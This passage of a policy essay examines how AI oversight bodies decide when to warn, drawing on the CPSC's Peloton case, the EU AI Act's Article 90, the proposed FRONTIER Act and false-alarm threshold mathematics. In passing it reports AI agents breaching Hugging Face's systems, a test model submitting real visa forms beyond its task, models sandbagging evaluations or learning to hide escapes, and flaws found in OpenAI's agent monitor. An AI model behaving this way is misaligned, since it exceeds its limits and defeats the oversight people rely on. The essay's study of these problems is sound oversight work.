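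Gyges's argument about funding seems the weakest. A $10 million grant that passed through another institution is a distant form of influence, and METR could probably survive without it. Whether the team is too small depends on the job. Two and a half people could study one question for eleven weeks, but they could not verify that a company of thousands was keeping its safety commitments, which is what Amodei's essay promised. Gyges is right about revocable access, and METR cannot fix that problem alone. A contract could help by setting a minimum term and requiring the company to give public reasons for ending it early. Governments could go further and guarantee access by law. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments might support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

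### Section 6(b) and the Peloton treadmill

The CPSC has legal powers that METR lacks, but it is less free to name a company. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act covers information that would let the public identify a product's manufacturer. The agency must normally send the company a summary of the information at least 15 days before releasing it and let the company comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair. If the company asks, the agency must include its comments in the release, and a company that still objects can ask a court to block publication. The commissioners can shorten the notice period if they find that public health and safety requires it.

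Section 6(b) protects companies from mistaken accusations, which can ruin a product before anyone corrects them. People at the CPSC tend to be critical of the rule. A CPSC statement carried by the National Law Review calls it a "gag order" that often leads to weeks of negotiation before any safety warning, and says no other federal health and safety agency faces such a restriction.

The dispute over Peloton's Tread+ treadmill shows how the rule works in practice. In March 2021 Peloton disclosed that a child had died in an accident involving the machine, and the CPSC announced an investigation. On 17 April the CPSC (2021) told consumers with small children or pets to stop using it. According to Consumer Reports' *Urgent Safety Warning Issued for Peloton Tread+ Treadmill*, the agency had linked the treadmill to at least 39 incidents since 2018, many of which injured a child. The warning included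 a formal finding that public health and safety required quick notice, the exception that section 6(b) allows.

Product Safety Letter's *Timing and Control of Safety Notices* (2021) reports that the agency included Peloton's rebuttal in the warning to comply with section 6(b). The same day, Peloton (2021) issued a statement calling the warning "inaccurate and misleading". It said owners had no reason to stop using the treadmill as long as they followed the safety instructions and kept children and pets away. Owners who read the news that weekend saw the manufacturer contradict the government's urgent warning.

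Consumer Reports, which tests products for shoppers, removed the Tread+ from its ratings on 21 April. On 5 May, 18 days after the warning, the CPSC (2021) and Peloton jointly announced a voluntary recall. Peloton stopped selling the machine and offered refunds. By then the number of reported incidents had risen above 70, perhaps because publicity led more owners to come forward. This recall and that of a second Peloton treadmill together covered about 126,000 machines, according to the law firm Wiley's *Peloton Recall Highlights Rise in Consumer Product Injuries During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021).

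Peloton clearly changed its conduct after the warning, but it had to consider a possible lawsuit as well as frightened customers. The CPSC usually needs a company's cooperation to recall a product, but it can sue to force a recall, as the Washington Post explained in a passage quoted by Pelo Buddy's *CPSC US Consumer Product Safety Commission Issues Warning*. The case is therefore better evidence about the publication rule in section 6(b) than about warnings alone. About a month passed between the first news of the death and the warning, though the investigation must have taken some of that time, and nobody can say how much was due to the rule.

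Section 6(b) may also have encouraged a leak. Hours before the warning, the Post published a story about the dispute that cited an unnamed official familiar with the CPSC's concerns. If an agency cannot speak publicly when its staff believe people are in danger, some of them will probably talk to reporters. The company then gets neither the confidentiality nor the careful, accurate statement that the rule was meant to provide.

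For an AI warning, a right of reply seems much less harmful than a redaction right. Peloton could contradict the CPSC in the agency's own press release, but it could not remove the incident count. Readers could compare the two accounts, and within three weeks the company had abandoned its position. Anthropic's redaction right lets it remove the evidence. The 15-day notice could do more damage in AI than with treadmills, particularly if the warning concerned a model due for release the following week.

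### When a finding is too sensitive to publish

Some evidence about frontier AI should stay private, at least for a while. A detailed account of how to get past a company's safeguards would help attackers, and a description of a better training method would help the company's rivals progress faster. An oversight body can still warn about such findings in several ways, and the best one depends on why the material is sensitive.

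An oversight body can warn the company first and the public later, which works well for a security flaw that the company can fix. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and METR published the results on 22 October. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its working systems, although METR has not verified this. Confidential notice is less suitable when the danger lies in a company's overall strategy, because there is nothing to patch and the company may use the time to argue. It also leaves people outside the company unprotected until the warning is made public.

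A fixed delay prevents the argument from going on indefinitely. The body tells the company when it will publish, and the company can comment but cannot move the date without a stated reason. Section 6(b) sets such a period, but adds requirements and a route to court that can make the actual wait much longer. Delay suits commercial secrets particularly well, since a training method loses its value once competitors have found it or something better. METR's conclusions could still have appeared in November, with the redacted evidence following after, say, a year. The published terms do not provide for this, so the redactions may be permanent even though the reason given for them will probably expire. The conclusions themselves should not be delayed, because if models help to build their successors, a warning held back for a year may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

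If the body cannot set a date for publication, it can at least say publicly that it is withholding something, as METR does. It could also negotiate the right to say whether the missing evidence makes the risk look higher or lower, since a reader who knows only that important evidence is missing cannot tell whether to be more or less worried. Such a statement would not have helped much with METR's most ambiguous material, but in a clearer case it would tell the public a good deal while revealing few secrets.

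Finally, a second reader can compare the full report with the public version and say whether the public version is a fair account. METR has done this for Anthropic's own reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on the redactions. However, the second reader's task has to include this comparison. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had seen five passages that were missing from the public version, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

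METR's November assessment had no second reader of this kind outside Anthropic. A government institute such as Britain's could take the role, but it shares advisers and funding ties with METR, and an organisation without those ties would be more convincing. The second reader would also need people able to understand the evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, pointed out in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods and that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Without the weights, a second reader could compare two versions of a report but could not repeat a test that required them.

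## What should set off an alarm

A body that can see evidence and publish it still has to decide which evidence justifies a warning. Its mandate can name a trigger, such as an accident or a test score, or leave the choice to its members. Early triggers usually rest on weaker evidence than late ones. If a trigger is precise enough for outsiders to check, a company can also work out how to avoid setting it off.

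### Incidents and near misses

Harm that has already happened is the easiest trigger to defend because it requires no forecast, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But a warning issued only after harm occurs comes too late for the first victims. That may be acceptable while accidents are small and people can learn from each one before the next, but such a warning is no use if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

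Somebody also has to notice the incident and report it. GovAI, an AI policy research group, writes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents broke into, and AI firms that chose to disclose them. Fischer and Presta (2026) likewise write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report.

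Even a legal duty to report covers only what the law defines as an incident. California has such a duty, but state officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, according to GovAI. That is probably because the state's law, SB 53, counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. In Europe, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that developers had to report the breach under the AI Act but may not have to report future ones. Herbosch sits on the EU's scientific panel.

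A near miss can set off an alarm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one at Anthropic, where a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model went to the State Department's website and submitted the real form instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic disclosed the episode in October. The White House's AI task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process.

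Near misses are more common than disasters and can expose the same weaknesses. They are also easier to hide, because there is often no victim to complain. A company can keep poor logs, or record an AI's escape as an ordinary software fault. Companies have more reason to hide near misses if reporting them leads to punishment, which is why American aviation regulators usually don't punish people who promptly report their own honest mistakes.

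A falling number of near misses is weak evidence of safety, even if every company reports honestly. If a developer trains a model against each detected escape, the count falls whether the model stops trying to escape or tries only when it is unlikely to be caught.

### Capability thresholds

A test score can justify a warning before anything has gone wrong. AI companies already set capability thresholds in their safety policies, including the one that METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. It also sets a lower alert threshold for each level, and a model that reaches it might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

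How far the alert threshold should be below the critical level depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the critical level is a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, and the company tests every three months. The alert threshold must then be no higher than 65. If it were 70, a model could score 69, raise no alarm, and reach 84 before the next test. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the threshold has to drop to 50. A company that never lowers its alert threshold will get less and less warning as its research speeds up, and METR estimates that Anthropic's research has roughly doubled in speed.

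The company also chooses the test and decides how hard to try to bring out the model's full abilities. The model's behaviour may also distort the result. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites research showing that frontier models can recognise some evaluations and deliberately underperform on them.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is harder to fake. But it measures effort more than danger, and it doesn't show how well a model is guarded. Capability test scores also show little about which systems a model can reach, and they don't cover dangers that nobody has written a test for.

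### Trends and broken promises

Some dangers become visible only when an outsider compares several companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about signs that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Such a trend would be worrying even if no single model had crossed a threshold and each company could truthfully say its own model was normal for the industry.

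A trend across companies can give the earliest warning, and one company cannot easily fake it. But the companies have to measure the same thing in the same way, and any of them can spoil the comparison by changing its methods or no longer publishing results. A body that waits for a trend will also react slowly when one company leaps ahead.

An oversight body can identify a broken safety commitment without making a forecast. It compares what a company promised with what it did, and can raise the alarm as soon as the company skips a promised test. A company can most easily avoid this trigger by rewriting the promise. Mehta notes that Anthropic's earlier scaling policy included commitments to pause or halt in some circumstances. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports. A body that looked only for broken promises would have had nothing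 to announce, although dropping a commitment to pause surely matters more than missing a minor deadline.

The trigger should therefore cover promises that a company weakens or withdraws. Even then it falls hardest on the companies that promised the most.

### Expert judgement

The UN panel has no fixed trigger for its thematic briefs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. The panel chose the Hugging Face breach as its subject. The panel was less worried about the damage than about how a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control.

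Expert judgement is the only trigger that can respond to a danger nobody foresaw when drafting the mandate. It can prompt a warning before any incident, although in this case the brief appeared about two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Its main weakness is that nobody can tell whether silence means the experts found no danger, failed to agree, or never looked. Companies and governments can exploit this by influencing who joins the panel or pressing its members to wait, and no rule will show that a warning was due. Experts in one field may also share blind spots.

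### Article 90, step by step

Article 90 of the EU AI Act combines expert judgement with written grounds. The scientific panel "may" send a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51, which determines which models carry the Act's heavier duties (European Commission, *Article 90*).

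According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model meets those conditions if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or if the Commission decides that it has an equivalent capability or impact, based on factors such as its dataset size and number of users. An alert on this ground is about classification, so it might mean only that a large model should be under stricter rules, without any sign that it is about to hurt someone.

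"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel does not have to prove that a risk exists, or even think it more likely than not. But the risk must be "concrete identifiable", so a weak suspicion is enough only if it is about something specific. A suspicion that one named model could help attackers shut down a power grid would probably qualify. A suspicion that the whole industry's models are becoming harder to monitor fits badly, since the article refers to "a general-purpose AI model". The panel could send a separate alert about each model, but that would obscure the industry-wide pattern that made the finding important.

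The European Commission's implementing regulation requires a majority of the panel's members to support an alert, which means 31 of the present 60. Missing the vote has the same effect as voting no. The panel's rules may allow a silence procedure, in which members who do not object count as agreeing, which would make an alert much easier to pass. A request for information from a developer needs support from only a third of the members.

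The alert must contain the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. It does not have to state how urgent the danger is, propose a remedy or include an expiry date. The panel can correct, modify or withdraw an alert after sending it.

The panel sends the alert to the AI Office, not to the public or the developer. The office can ask for more information before it decides whether to act, and its two-week deadline does not start until it has that information. The office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before the Commission uses its powers over the developer. If the office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

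The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert. This seems backwards, because 31 experts who suspect that a model is dangerous could get less explanation than a single rapporteur whose document request the office refused.

The panel does not seem to have issued a qualified alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions none, and none appears to have become public by early December. But alerts can stay secret, so the panel may have sent one.

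The panel has also influenced the AI Office informally. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models, and AI that improves itself. Afterwards the panel contributed questions to the office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. This informal route works well while the panel and the office share a concern, but the formal alert would matter more if the office were unwilling to investigate.

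Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers believe the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's powers. If they are right, the panel could lawfully send a well-founded alert about an unreleased model, and the office might be unable to follow it up. That would be a large gap, because a company's most capable model is often one it has not yet released. The current requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may help settle the question.

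### The FRONTIER Act's definitions

American lawmakers have proposed much broader triggers. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". The definition has four parts, and three of them require no harm:

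- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights;
- a model deceives its own developer in order to subvert controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour;
- the developer loses control of a model.

The Hugging Face breach would very probably have counted as a loss of control, but California's officials did not think it met their state's definition. The exception for tests is sensible because without it, every successful test for deception would produce a federal report. However, a 72-hour deadline achieves little if the company does not understand what it has seen, which was the case for OpenAI's engineers between May and July.

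The bill sets a far higher threshold for suspending a model than for reporting. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The difference is reasonable, since an unnecessary report does much less harm than an unnecessary shutdown.

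The bill would require about five of the largest developers to retain licensed outside verifiers, who must refer a catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers would report incidents to an official with no duty to pass the reports on. Those reports would need to contain only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, which is less explanation than Article 90 requires from a panel of volunteers.

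### Triggers borrowed from banking

Before 2008, regulators mostly examined banks one at a time and paid too little attention to risks that many banks shared. Mehta argued in July 2026 that AI oversight has the same gap, and proposed a system for the models that companies use internally. Companies and outside testers would report to a government clearing house, which would look for patterns across the sector. A signal might fire if the same kind of jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) worked at two or more companies within one reporting period, or if several companies crossed a declared capability threshold at about the same time.

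Mehta also proposes a number for how much damage a misaligned model could do, called effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the compute used in training. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous model in the sector for *A* and the most widely deployed model for *R*.

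Mehta's example is a research agent that about 400 people use inside one company. Its *C* is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, its *A* is 0.70 and its *R* is 0.15, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, so *A* could be as high as 0.85 and *R* as high as 0.25. Those higher values give an ECAR of about 6.4 × 10²⁵. Mehta's illustrative top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the agent falls into it only on the cautious estimate. A company that wanted a lower score would have to disclose more, an attractive feature that most triggers lack.

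A second measure discounts testing by people who lack independence or access. Testers in the example spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but only 588 count after the discounts, below the illustrative minimum of 1,000. Under Mehta's full scheme, this shortfall would lead to restrictions on the agent, including the loss of its ability to write to a system that feeds the company's products. A warning-only body could use the measurements but not impose the restrictions.

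The formula has a serious weakness as an alarm. It scores autonomy relative to the current leader, so a model's score can fall without the model becoming any safer. Suppose the most autonomous system in the sector becomes twice as autonomous while the agent in the example stays the same. The agent's cautious value of *A* drops from 0.85 to 0.425, its ECAR drops to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it leaves the top tier. If every company's models become more autonomous at the same rate, *A* does not change for any of them, so the formula misses the kind of shared build-up it was designed to detect.

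Mehta's sector-wide index partly compensates. It tracks how fast the combined ECAR of the most important companies is rising, along with results from dangerous-capability tests and trends on agent benchmarks. A fixed scale for autonomy would still be better.

Mehta also acknowledges that companies could choose flattering assumptions, as banks did, and that the scores are "estimates layered on estimates" that might give false assurance. Nobody yet collects the data needed to compare companies properly. The simple cross-company signals look more useful for now than the formula, because an oversight body could start looking for a jailbreak that works on two companies' models without first agreeing on how to score autonomy.

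### Must warn or may warn

A mandatory trigger protects the people who issue warnings. If the rules require an alarm, a company gains little by lobbying the chair, and critics have less reason to claim that the body timed the alarm for political effect. But a rigid rule will produce alarms about trivial events, and officials who dislike those alarms may avoid recording findings that would trigger them.

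Discretion lets an oversight body avoid pointless alarms, but also lets it stay silent without explaining why. Mehta borrows a compromise from bank regulation called "guided discretion". When the sector-wide index rises, the coordinator must respond publicly and give reasons, but it still decides whether to tighten controls. The World Health Organization's rules for declaring a health emergency similarly combine written criteria with a decision by its director-general.

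The compromise seems particularly suitable for a warning-only body. A fixed trigger would require it to decide whether to warn and to publish its reasons, but not to issue a warning. Companies might object that even a decision not to warn draws attention to an incident. That is a real drawback, but a modest one compared with never knowing whether the body examined the incident.

### Levels and expiry dates

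A body with only one alarm level may hesitate to use it for anything short of an emergency. Several levels let it warn earlier, but they can also become meaningless, and the American terrorism scale is the best-known example of this.

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism, rising from green for low through blue, yellow, and orange to red for severe. Over the next nine years the national level never fell below yellow. The government used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain to the United States, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. The threat level for air travel then stayed at orange until the government retired the scale.

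Green and blue were probably unusable from the start, because no official wanted to have announced a low risk shortly before an attack. Officials had to review the level regularly, but no level expired automatically, so somebody had to lower it and take the blame if that proved wrong. People also could not learn from the colour alone where the danger was or what to do about it.

The Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded alerts in April 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had two levels. An "elevated" alert warned of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warned of one that was also specific and impending. Each alert was to describe the threat, recommend precautions and expire on a stated date unless the department extended it.

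The new design went too far in the other direction. By December 2015 the department had not issued a single alert. It then added a lower category, the bulletin, for general threats that did not justify an alert. Bulletins expired too, but for several years the department replaced each one with another, usually after about six months. An expiry date means somebody has to look at a warning again, but they can still renew it out of habit.

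The number of warning levels should match the number of different things the addressee can do. An AI company can investigate and reply, or it can restrict a model at once, so two levels are probably enough. Expiry matters more in AI than in counter-terrorism, because a warning about one model may be out of date when its successor arrives. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a fresh finding. This is a good safeguard against automatic renewal, and a warning-only body could adopt the same rule for its alarms.

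### A trigger clause and three tests

A clause that combines these features might read:

> The body must decide within 14 days whether to warn if it has reason to suspect that: (a) an AI system has acted outside the limits its developer set, even if nobody was harmed, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke it; (b) a model has reached a published danger line, or may reach it before the next test; (c) the same dangerous behaviour or weakness has appeared at two or more companies within six months; or (d) a company has broken, weakened or withdrawn a published safety commitment. The body may also warn of any other serious danger that its members identify. It must publish every decision with its reasons, including a decision not to warn. A warning must say who should do what, and whether they should act at once or investigate and reply. It lapses after 90 days unless the body publishes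 fresh reasons for renewing it.

The low standard of suspicion determines only when the body must decide whether to warn, not how probable the harm must be before it issues a warning.

Suppose a company is testing how well an agent fixes software. The agent finds an open connection and copies two harmless files to an outside server, and engineers close the connection within an hour. The clause requires a decision because the agent went beyond its limits, and the body would probably explain in a paragraph why it was not issuing a warning. That works well for one incident, but if agents across the industry did this 40 times a month, separate decisions would overwhelm a team of METR's size. The body would need to deal with similar incidents together, or it would be tempted to change its definitions so that they no longer required a decision.

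In another case, four companies plant examples of misbehaviour to check their monitoring systems. Over six months, the share they catch falls from 95% to 88% at one company, 93% to 87% at another, 96% to 90% at a third and 91% to 85% at the last. Each company has set its danger line at 80%, so none has raised an alarm. If the decline continued at the same rate, the weakest system would fall below 80% within another six months. Article 90 would be a poor fit because no single model stands out. The draft clause covers the shared decline, and the body could ask all four companies to investigate and reply. The companies could obscure the trend by changing the planted examples, so the body should ask them to keep running the old test alongside any new one.

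The hardest case is a company that has published no safety commitments or danger lines, reports no incidents and keeps its best model for internal use. If a former engineer tells the body that this model is helping to design its successor and that nobody reviews the changes it makes, nothing on the list applies, and the body can act only on its members' judgement. It has one witness and no documents, and the company can refuse to answer. Instead of raising an alarm, the body might do better to ask publicly who reviews the model's changes, so that the public at least knows if the company does not reply.

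A company that publicly promised to review every change and then missed one would meet a fixed trigger immediately. A more secretive competitor would get more benefit of the doubt. A warning-only body cannot remove that advantage by redrafting the trigger, because it cannot make companies publish commitments.

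## How sure to be before warning: the costs of false alarms and of silence

Once a trigger requires an oversight body to decide whether to warn, the body needs a warning threshold, the probability of serious harm above which it should issue a warning. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed warning would do. It can be far below the 50% standard of civil courts, which ask whether a claim is more likely true than not.

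### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that serious harm will follow if nobody acts. Assume for now that the addressee acts on every warning and that acting prevents the harm. Let *F* be the burden of needless precautions after a false alarm, and let *M* be the net loss from staying silent about a real danger, which is the harm that precautions would have prevented minus the burden of taking them.

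The expected cost of warning by mistake is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of staying silent by mistake is *pM*. The body should warn when the second is larger, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If *F* is 1 and *M* is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. When a body warns at exactly that probability, about 50 of every 51 warnings will be false alarms. Those warnings do as much harm as they prevent, because 50 needless precautions do as much harm as one avoidable disaster. The body's false alarm ratio over all its warnings should be lower, since it will sometimes be much surer than 2%.

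Meteorologists have long used a version of this rule. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's shepherd boy. Answering his cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of one is above 10%. At that threshold, as many as nine in ten of his alarms might be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

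*M* includes only harm that a warning could still prevent. A disaster that nobody can avert has an *M* of zero, however terrible it is, and a late warning has a smaller *M* than an early one. The threshold also depends on what the body asks for in its warning, so a body with two alarm levels needs a threshold for each. Suppose that *F* is 0.1 for an investigation, a tenth of its value for restricting a model at once, and that *M* is 25 because an investigation would avert half the harm. The body should then ask for an investigation at any probability above 0.4%. Restriction would add 0.9 to *F* and avert the other half of the harm, so it becomes the better request only above about 3.5%. If restriction were the only option, the body would have to demand it at 2%.

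### Rare dangers and imperfect tests

Evidence that looks strong can leave the probability of harm quite low if the danger is rare. Suppose that 1 in 100 AI models is dangerous in a particular way, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, would be right.

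Of the models this test flags, 15% are dangerous. Many people would guess about 90%, because they confuse the chance that a dangerous model fails the test with the chance that a model that fails is dangerous. A company could truthfully object that 85% of the flags are wrong, but the body should still warn, because 15% is well above a threshold of 2%.

If only 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous, fewer than 2% of the same test's flags are correct, and a flag alone no longer quite justifies a warning. Making the test more sensitive would hardly help. In the first example, catching every dangerous model would raise the share of correct flags from 15% to only 17%, whereas wrongly flagging half as many safe models would raise it to 27%.

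A second test is often the easiest improvement. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent, a model that fails both has a 77% chance of being dangerous in the first example and a 24% chance in the second. But independence is hard to get in AI. Both tests may miss the same dangers, and a model that recognises one evaluation may well recognise the other. Nobody knows the underlying rate of dangerous models, so any figure for *p* is partly a judgement, and the body should explain how it reached that figure.

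### When few addressees act

The basic rule assumes that the addressee always acts, which is unrealistic for a body that cannot force anyone. Let *r* be the share of addressees who act on a warning, or the chance that a single addressee does. Let *K* be the trust that the body loses with each false alarm, measured in the same units as *F* and *M*. A false alarm now costs *rF* + *K*, because only some addressees take needless precautions but the body loses trust anyway. A correct warning saves only *rM*. The threshold becomes

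(*rF* + *K*) / (*r*(*F* + *M*) + *K*)

If a false alarm costs no trust, *r* cancels out and the threshold goes back to 2%. Being ignored is therefore no reason by itself to warn less often. But if *K* is 1, the threshold rises quickly as fewer addressees act:

| Share who act (*r*) | Warning threshold, with *F* = 1, *M* = 50 and *K* = 1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 5% | 30% |
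| 1% | 67% |

An oversight body whose warnings are mostly ignored gains little when they are right and is still harmed when they are wrong, so it has a reason to stop issuing them. A company can exploit this by visibly ignoring a few warnings. The body may then withhold the next one without the company ever having to argue with it.

This reasoning depends on estimating *K* well. Trust matters because it makes people act on later warnings, so *K* should measure future harm, not staff embarrassment. For example, with the same *M* of 50, *K* would be 1 if each false alarm made the addressee 2 percentage points less likely to act on one later warning of a real danger. A body can also reduce *K* by explaining why an alarm was false. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, Mackie (2023) advises agencies to do so because people who understand the reason usually respond to the next alarm.

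The table also treats *K* as fixed, which probably exaggerates the case for silence, because a body that nobody believes has little trust left to lose. If *K* shrinks in proportion to *r*, the threshold stays the same however few addressees act. For example, it is always 11% if *K* is five times *r*. But some losses do not shrink with *r*. METR could lose its access to a company over a false alarm even if that company had never acted on its warnings.

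A body can also lose trust through a miss, and the formula leaves this out. Critics accused the World Health Organization of overreacting to influenza in 2009 and of waiting too long over Ebola in 2014. If we call the trust lost through a miss *S* and add it to the cost of silence, then with *r* at 0.2 and *S* at 10, the threshold falls from 11% to about 6%. To bring it back to 2%, *S* would have to be 50 times *K*, the same ratio as *M* to *F*. That seems unlikely for most bodies, because outsiders can see a false alarm but may never learn that a body had evidence of a danger and kept quiet.

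Roulston and Smith let the share of people who act on a warning depend on the threshold for issuing it. A lower threshold brings more false alarms, so fewer people respond. In their simplest version, every forecast probability is equally common and the share who respond equals the threshold. If precautions cost very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58%. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, a threshold that would be much too high if everybody obeyed.

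That result is not a good reason for an AI body to wait until it is 60% sure. Roulston and Smith assume how users' responses depend on the warning threshold, and they acknowledge that researchers understand this relationship poorly. The benefit of raising the threshold also depends on the hazard. Where precautions cost 1% of the loss, confident forecasts are common and users are only mildly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold is about 30%, which cuts average costs by more than half. Where confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant, the best adjustment saves less than 5%, because the near-certain forecasts that would persuade those users to act are very rare. An AI catastrophe looks much more like the second case.

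They prefer forecasters to publish probabilities and let each user weigh false alarms against missed events. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022) illustrates a difficulty with this. The boy announces a 5% chance of a wolf, the villagers find none, and they call him an alarmist. But one warning without a wolf is almost no evidence about whether 5% was right. Even if the figure were right every time, 20 such warnings would have a 36% chance of passing without a wolf. About 60 in a row without a wolf would be strong evidence that the boy's figure was too high, but an AI oversight body may never issue that many comparable warnings.

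Publishing the probability is still worthwhile, because the addressee can then see what the body is claiming and critics can challenge the number. But the probability is not enough to decide whether to act when one party pays for the precautions and another suffers the harm.

### What *F* and *M* contain for AI

A false alarm about a frontier model can do real damage. A hospital or research group may wait months for a tool that was safe. The developer's share price may fall, and its customers may move to a rival whose model is no safer but has had less scrutiny. If the developer slows down and the rival does not, the less careful company may take the lead. A government may also impose a restriction that stays in force long after the evidence for it has been discredited.

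Most of these losses are recoverable, since a company can relaunch a model it withdrew by mistake. But nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them, or revive the victims of an attack. Failing to warn also takes away time to prepare, because even a warning that does not stop a release may give banks and power companies a few weeks to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

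The company and its investors bear much of *F* and notice it at once, while *M* falls mostly on other people, some of whom may not be born yet. If a company would bear the whole cost of precautions but only a tenth of the cost of a miss, its threshold is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, against 2% for society as a whole. At a probability of 10%, the body would be right to warn and it would be in the company's interest to refuse to act, even though they agree about the evidence. Better evidence would not end that dispute unless it moved the probability above 17%. A liability rule or a law could end it by making the company bear more of *M*.

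People disagree about *M* partly because no AI catastrophe has happened from which to measure it. They also disagree about values, especially how much worse it would be for everyone to die than for nearly everyone to die, and about how much harm a warning would avoid. If a competitor will build an equally dangerous model three months later, persuading one company to stop only delays the danger by three months, and *M* is limited by what people can do in that time.

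These disagreements greatly change the threshold for warning. With *F* at 1, it is 17% if *M* is 5, 2% if *M* is 50, and 0.2% if *M* is 500. Two experts who agree that a danger has a 1% probability may therefore disagree about whether to warn, and more testing will not settle that.

According to the National Academies, the economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefits, it may be enough to have "at least a reasonable doubt". This seems right for moderately large values of *M*, but the argument fails when *M* is extremely large. If *M* is a million times *F*, the threshold is one in a million. No existing test can distinguish a risk of one in a million from no risk, so the body would have to warn about every frontier model, and nobody could tell from its warnings which models to worry about. It would then need to rank dangers, or ask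 for precautions cheap enough to apply to every model.

Technical experts have no special authority to decide how to weigh a delayed medicine against a small chance of mass death. A legislature or the body's founders could set the ratio of *M* to *F* in the mandate and leave the experts to estimate *p*. If nobody will set it, the body should at least publish the ratio it uses.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

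Companies often argue that a low threshold will produce many costly mistakes. Hansen and Tickner tested that claim for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), using cases from health and environmental regulation. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a handful of books and reports.

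They confirmed a case as false only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They took "high confidence" to start at 67%. Four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize, expecting a plant disease to return and ruin the harvest.
- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
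- In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- For years the FDA held back approval of food irradiation, which later reviews found safe for consumers.

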